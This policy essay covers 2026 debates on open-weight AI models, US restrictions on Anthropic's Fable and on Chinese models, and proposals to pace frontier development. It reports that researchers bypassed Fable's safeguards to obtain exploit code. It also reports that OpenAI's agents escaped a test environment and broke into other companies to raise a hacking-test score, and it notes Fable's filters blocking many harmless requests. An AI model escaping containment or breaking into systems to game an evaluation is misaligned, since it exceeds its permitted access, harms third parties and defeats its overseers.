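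Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what led to the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models. Several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were sound, the order did not keep this particular ability from foreigners, who could get it from a Chinese developer.

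The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises to look for security risks and report malicious activity, according to DW. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, both the order and the new filter would have come too late to restrict copies people had already downloaded.

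Chinese developers gained publicity at once. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order and that its shares rose by more than 30% on 15 June. Z.ai said publicly that a handful of rules should not be able to withdraw frontier intelligence. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality, and that companies and governments would now explore models from outside the United States.

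It is harder to tell how many customers switched. The best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of competing models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, gives weekly shares for each developer, which add up as follows:

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
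| Five Chinese developers' share | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| All traffic, in trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

Z.ai reached 6.7% by the end of the month, but the Chinese developers' combined share hardly changed, because DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent lost share. (The figures for the first two weeks leave out Z.ai's older model, which had less than 2% of the traffic.) Anthropic's share fell three points from its peak, but it still handled about a fifth more traffic than in the week before it released Fable.

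Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* describes a larger effect. It reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78% more than American models. But the comparison with May begins before Anthropic had released Fable, and Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February. Price was another reason to switch. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi, which cost about a twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's newest models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts Chinese models' share of American companies' OpenRouter traffic at about 60% in July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. The order can account for only a small part of such a long rise.

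The episode is also a poor test of what happens when a leader slows down. Anthropic's customers lost access to a model, but the company still had it and could go on developing the next one. Taking Fable offline brought Chinese developers no closer to the frontier and, if anything, gave them less chance to distil it. Eighteen days was long enough to show that some customers will try a free alternative when a firm holds back a product, but too short to show whether they would stay or whether the lost sales would eventually slow the firm's research.

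### The proposal to restrict Chinese models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were again discussing measures that could amount to a ban on advanced Chinese models. They had considered several in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence.
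- Security agencies could publish a warning to discourage companies from using Chinese models.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and supporters of restrictions had a new argument in Kimi K3. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

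The administration then distinguished open weights from distillation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, praised the use of distillation to make smaller and cheaper models but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Fable on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for such cases, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Fable had been on sale for about three days in June and fifteen in July before Kimi K3's launch, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have affected only the last stage of K3's training.

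The New York Times later reported that Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff had spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models. They backed off for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises the report. Industry officials expected no tough measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

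A ban would probably have done little for the American lead at the frontier. Chinese developers would have lost some paying customers but continued their research, and American start-ups would have lost cheap models to build on. The stronger arguments for restrictions concern security and dependence on Chinese suppliers.

### The companies' letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July American technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 179 signatories at launch, according to Just Security, and 235 by the time Willison wrote *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX. Google and OpenAI joined after the launch. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

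Many signatories have a direct interest in free models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers, and DoorDash and Uber are customers. OpenAI is a less obvious supporter because it sells closed models, but it had already published gpt-oss and could back the letter without promising to publish a more capable model.

The signatories argue that American leadership depends more on how widely the country uses AI than on any single frontier model. They write that open weights let organisations choose a cheaper model for ordinary work, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They ask the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that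 the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

The signatories argue that the United States should supply open-weight models to the world, starting with American industry. This does not answer the worry that the US lead is only months long, and the signatories never mention China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

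Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Both statements could be true, because sanctioning a company accused of distillation is different from banning open weights. In June, Anthropic had written to senators asking them to act against Alibaba, which it accused of the largest distillation attack it had seen.

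Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain military superiority or repress its people. He argued that whether the models have open weights is irrelevant to that danger. The worst case might be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His second fear is that people will misuse capable models or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thought open-weight models could be riskier in this respect, but noted that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

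He asked for three measures instead of a ban. The first was for the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. The second was to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he believes can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. The third was to require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release.

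His argument about distillation also applies to American open weights, although he did not say so in the reply. If copying a closed model's answers through fraudulent accounts can save a Chinese developer months, publishing the weights of an equally good model should save it at least as much time. It would therefore be consistent for Anthropic to ask American firms not to publish the weights of frontier models. Its proposed safety tests would not by themselves prevent such releases.

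### Attackers and defenders

The two sides disagree more directly about whether openness makes people safer. The companies argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find flaws and rehearse attacks. They also argue that many independent teams can examine an open model, and that relying on a few closed models concentrates the risk of failure.

The events of June support part of this argument. Institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos models for security work, and the order cut off those using Mythos 5 overnight. The government let a group of American organisations resume using it on 26 June, and Anthropic was still arranging access for other partners when the controls ended. A defender who had downloaded a comparable model could have kept using it the whole time. Closed models can also refuse legitimate work.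 Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the filter it added in June interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

Amodei doubts that wider access generally favours defenders. His best example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. He also rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and wants such questions tested case by case. In computer security, his side can point to the early access that defenders had to Mythos Preview, since publishing the weights would have given attackers the model on the same day.

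Software and biology differ in how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. A software company that finds a flaw can often send a fix to all its users within days, although some users install it much later. Vaccines take much longer. The case for openness is therefore strongest in software, especially after defenders have had time to use a new model first, and weakest in biology.

The companies' argument is also limited by its premise that defenders need to match what attackers have. This supports publishing an American open model as good as the best Chinese one, which attackers can already use, but not a much better one, which would improve both sides' tools.

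### The calls to pace the frontier

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a hacking test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its model training, and that he later said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

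A week after the disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August, 1,324 people had signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems improve AI. Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set a common pace.

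The employees' request does not mention open weights. Altman supported both their effort and the companies' letter of 24 July, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as trying to take both sides. The two positions are compatible as long as the published models stay well behind the frontier, but they conflict if a published model is good enough at AI research to speed up the process that the employees want to control.

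In his September essay, Amodei went further and wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
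2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

This was a more concrete commitment to use up a lead than Anthropic had made in its May paper on 2028. In November, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

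The answer to the objection about China in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, including the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. This argument depends on the size of the usable lead. If AI Futures Project is right that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, a moderate slowdown could last longer than that before China caught up.

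In an exchange on X that summer, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would limit the very best models and leave alone developers who are catching up, including those with open weights. This would take business from the leading labs and help their challengers. He also welcomed reports that the administration would test open models as they approached the frontier. He thought open weights spread power a little but mostly shifted it towards whoever had the most chips, much as Bostrom had argued nine years earlier.

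### Zuckerberg's objection to a month's delay

Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on 10 August, the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. He told Axios that he worried more about centralised control of AI than about any specific risk that others raise, and that he wanted to put the technology "in everybody's hands". Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that he warned that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership while foreign models raced ahead.

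He was probably thinking of the executive order that Trump signed in June, which lets the government ask for access to a model up to 30 days before release. How much a month's delay reduces the US lead depends on whether the developer can keep working during it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months. If it works on the next model while the government tests the last one, each release comes a month late, and the country's lead in released models shrinks by one month but no further. If the company must wait for approval before it starts the next model, each generation takes five months, and a rival at full speed gains about 2.4 months a year.

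The first case is closer to the June order, which covers release but not training. Companies also lose less than a month if they already spend weeks on their own tests. Zuckerberg's warning is stronger against Amodei's speed limit, which would slow development. Amodei intends that slowdown because he wants to trade some progress for safety work. The dispute is about whether the US lead is large enough to allow it.

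If a single month matters that much, that is also a reason not to publish weights, because an American release that saves a Chinese developer one month shortens the lead as much as a one-month delay does. Zuckerberg can answer that Meta's open models have been too far behind the frontier to save leading Chinese developers any time. This is probably true of the models Meta has published since 2025. He could also say that leadership means having the most users. But Meta waited 71 days before publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and it kept Muse Wonder closed.

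### One publisher in a coordinated slowdown

Suppose the leading American firms agree to advance at half speed, but another American firm, four months behind them, continues at full speed and keeps publishing its models. Chinese developers, six months behind the leaders, also continue at full speed. The publishing firm and the Chinese developers each gain half a month on the leaders every month, and the Chinese developers can use any published model immediately.

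| What the American follower does | When it reaches the leaders | When Chinese developers have a model as good |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its weights private and slows down at the frontier | Month 8 | Month 12 |
| Publishes each model at once and slows down at the frontier | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Publishes each model two months late and slows down at the frontier | Month 8 | Month 12 |
| Publishes each model at once and never slows down | Month 8, then overtakes them | Month 8, then overtake them |

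The slowdown can continue if an open-weight publisher joins it on reaching the frontier, but the leaders then have eight months before Chinese developers draw level instead of twelve. In month 8, the developers' own work would still be two months behind, so Chinese research would be less advanced than the models China could use. As with any single release, it is uncertain whether the developers could use a downloaded model to make up those two months.

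A permanent exemption for open-weight developers would undermine pacing even if nobody in China downloaded their weights. The exempt publisher would overtake the other American firms in month 8, and those firms would then have little reason to keep their promise to slow down. Amodei's version avoids this problem because it exempts followers only while they are behind.

A short delay before publication can restore the full twelve months. In the example, two months is enough because the American follower is two months ahead of Chinese developers. If it had no lead over them, it could publish immediately without changing anything. American open models were probably in that position in the autumn of 2026, when Kimi K3 was already free to download. A Chinese developer could still spread near-frontier models to everyone else by publishing them, and no American agreement would bind it. This is one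 reason Amodei's plan needs the third step.

Published weights create a different problem for the first step, because an embedded evaluator can watch what a company does with its own models but not what other people do after downloading them. If a model can carry out AI research, its users could run experiments that no evaluator sees. Most would lack the chips to get far, but a large company or a government outside the agreement might have enough.

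### Rules for weights that nobody can recall

A rule for open weights has to take effect before publication, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The tests also need to cover what someone could do after removing the safeguards, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

Amodei wants such tests to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, with an exemption for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to work fully, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it shares that interest. An American requirement alone would still stop an American firm from being the first to publish a dangerous model.

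Any such rule needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold decides what it protects:

- **The company's size.** California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million. This spares small firms the paperwork, but it suits open weights badly, since a small firm can sometimes train a strong model cheaply and the danger of published weights does not depend on who published them.
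- **A fixed level of ability.** This suits dangers such as help with biological weapons. Ordinary models will eventually pass any fixed level, so the rule covers more of them each year unless officials raise it.
- **Distance from the frontier.** This is the only one of the three that tracks a national lead. It would let through a model that was dangerous but no longer new, like those that matched Fable's demonstration in June.

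A law would need a fixed level to prevent misuse and a relative one to protect the lead. If a model passed the safety tests but was too close to the frontier, the natural remedy would be to delay opening it, as with Muse Spark 1.2, but until foreign developers have comparable models. This would keep most of the benefits described in the July letter, since few start-ups need the newest model. But someone would have to judge how far ahead the model was on the day of release.

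No federal agency has that job. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and calls for the government to gather evidence first. That evidence would also be useful for assessing American releases, because a test that compares an American open model with the best Chinese one shows how much China would gain from the release.

### The administration's position

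On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for the testing that Trump's June order had called for. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it exempts American open-weight models and covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which their makers would voluntarily submit before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Executives told Ramkumar's newspaper that skipping the voluntary review would be risky.

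The exemption covers the models that the government would find hardest to control after release. In June officials had cut off all foreigners from a closed model because of one reported way around its safeguards, yet in August they did not ask to see open-weight models before release, even though any foreigner could download them. A practical defence is that no American open-weight model was then at the frontier, so a rule limited to state-of-the-art models would have covered few or none of them. The exemption would start to matter once an American firm released a frontier model with open weights.

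Officials may have allowed for that case. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt open models might have to undergo review later if their abilities advanced sharply. This fits Amodei's understanding that testing would extend to open models near the frontier. Outsiders could not check this because the White House had not published the framework by mid-October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists the framework's coverage among what remained unclear.

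The administration has continued to favour American open weights without giving them special priority. Its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security left them out, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The administration has also continued to threaten sanctions against Chinese companies that it accuses of covert distillation. The software industry was still asking for reassurance at the end of the year. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had argued to Congress that open weights lower the cost of AI across the economy.
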